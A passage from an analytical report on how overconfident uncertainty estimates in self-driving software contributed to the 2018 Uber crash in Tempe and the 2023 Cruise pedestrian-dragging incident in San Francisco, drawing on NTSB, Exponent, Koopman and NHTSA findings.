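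An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system closely because it rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB also listed the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

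### Whether overconfidence caused the Tempe crash

Overconfidence may also have been a cause, despite the operator's inattention, because either an attentive operator or a more cautious car could have prevented the crash. To apply the attribution test from the first section, suppose the software had still predicted that the woman would most likely continue along the next lane, but had correctly assigned a substantial probability to her entering the car's lane. If the planner had acted on that probability, gentle braking would have been enough to prevent the crash.

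The log does not show how much probability the software assigned to that possibility, or whether the planner would have responded to it. It does support the narrower conclusion that the planner did not use evidence of uncertainty. The wrong labels and the missing jaywalking goal were also prediction failures, and correcting them could have prevented the crash without any uncertainty estimate.

Uber's simulation does not separate these causes. It replayed the sensor data with software from September 2018, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allowed for jaywalking, but it also included other changes. Nobody reported a test in which the labels stayed wrong and only the treatment of uncertainty changed.

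A second safety system might have helped even if the uncertainty estimate had been no better. Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the benefit, but it still illustrates the value of a backup that does not share the first system's assumptions.

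### The San Francisco collision

In 2023, Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved forward about 6 m with her underneath, injuring her further.

Cruise (2024) released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise blacked out much of the detail about how its software worked. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in these documents and examined what they imply for safety engineering. He recommends assuming that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. His account depends on the same documents, so it offers an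 independent interpretation but no new evidence of what happened.

The Cruise car had correctly recognised and tracked the woman as she walked through its lane and into the Nissan's. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman argues that high confidence in such a prediction is a risky reason to accelerate, since a faster car has less time to respond to a surprise, and that accelerating may have broken California's traffic rules. The woman did leave the lane in time, as predicted, so this decision does not show that the confidence was too high.

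At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path, so it missed this danger. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and the Cruise car did not brake until the last 0.25 seconds.

According to Exponent's analysis, which Cruise published, the car could have avoided the pedestrian only if it had started braking by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. Exponent concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.78-second figure, because the car would have had about two seconds after the Nissan hit her to start braking and still stop in time. Exponent argues more convincingly that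 a human driver would probably have hit her too, because drivers typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

### A wrong judgement about the impact

After an impact, the Cruise car's software had to decide whether to stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. It made this decision in several steps:

1. Sensors detected contact with the car.
2. The software determined where the impact had occurred from the position of the tracked object just before contact.
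3. It treated any object that was not a motor vehicle or similarly large as a possible pedestrian.
4. It chose a response based on the location and estimated severity of the impact. A frontal impact in this case would have led to an emergency stop, and a side impact led to pulling over.

The second step failed. The woman was lying close to the front of the car, where the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The software located her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stopped there, but it then moved, partly because the map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

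The third step handled uncertainty about what the car had hit well. In the second before impact, the software had repeatedly lost and regained the label "pedestrian", but its response did not change because it treated unidentified objects as people, whereas the software in Tempe treated an unidentified object as something that would not move. Cruise's design had no similar safeguard for uncertainty about where the object was.

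The Cruise car stopped for about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. He suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars to move again quickly because stranded robotaxis had drawn criticism for blocking traffic, though he has no direct evidence of this.

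The software did not recognise the woman while the car was dragging her, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. The car stopped because her body made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and the software treated this as a sign of reduced driving ability. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 30 m.

### Whether overconfidence caused the dragging

Chow's rule gives the certainty the car would have needed before moving. Suppose blocking the lane while remote staff look at the cameras does 1 unit of harm, and moving with a person underneath does 10,000. Ignoring other harms, the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.01%. That certainty would be hard to justify just after the car had hit a possible pedestrian whom its sensors could barely see.

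If the car had made the same best guess of a side impact but estimated its uncertainty realistically, staying put would have been the right decision and would have led to a better outcome. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the car would have remained stationary with a software update the company developed afterwards. Exponent likewise concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. The dragging therefore comes closer to meeting the attribution test than anything else in the two crashes.

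The public record is not detailed enough to show whether an overconfident estimate was responsible. If the software put the chance of a side impact at 99.99%, its estimate was probably overconfident. If it put the chance at 60% and pulled over anyway, the rule for choosing a response was at fault. Or the software may have treated the last tracked position as fact without calculating any probability. Cruise did not state in its recall report whether the update changed the estimate, the rule or both.

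The Cruise car's overconfidence about the impact can plausibly explain only the additional injuries the woman suffered when the car dragged her. Its confidence had nothing to do with her injuries from the Nissan. Earlier braking could have prevented or reduced her injuries from the Cruise car's first impact, but the record does not show that a wrong uncertainty estimate delayed the brakes.

### From one crash to a failure rate

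Cruise estimated that, because of this defect, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the time of the accident, its cars had driven just over five million miles. By that estimate, the chance of at least one such collision over those miles was about 5% to 39%. One accident cannot narrow this range much, and investigators examined the defect only because the accident had happened.

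The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also reviewed Cruise's records. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car tried to avoid the pedestrian. The summary does not report how often the software misjudged the location of an impact, and five collisions would be too few to check whether its confidence was calibrated. NHTSA closed the case because Cruise had recalled the software and gone out of business, so the closure does not show that the cars were safe around pedestrians.

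The Tempe record has a similar gap. Uber's test cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times, but the NTSB report does not include how often labels changed repeatedly on trips without a crash. If it happened on one trip in ten, a rule that slowed the car each time would have done so about 5,000 times on that route. Gentle slowing might be acceptable if it prevented a death, but hard braking could cause other crashes. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the report does not indicate whether sudden braking contributed.

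To choose such a rule, engineers would need logs from both ordinary trips and crashes, recording the probability of each label and the object's later path. They could then measure how often an unstable label precedes a dangerous movement and base the car's response on that risk.
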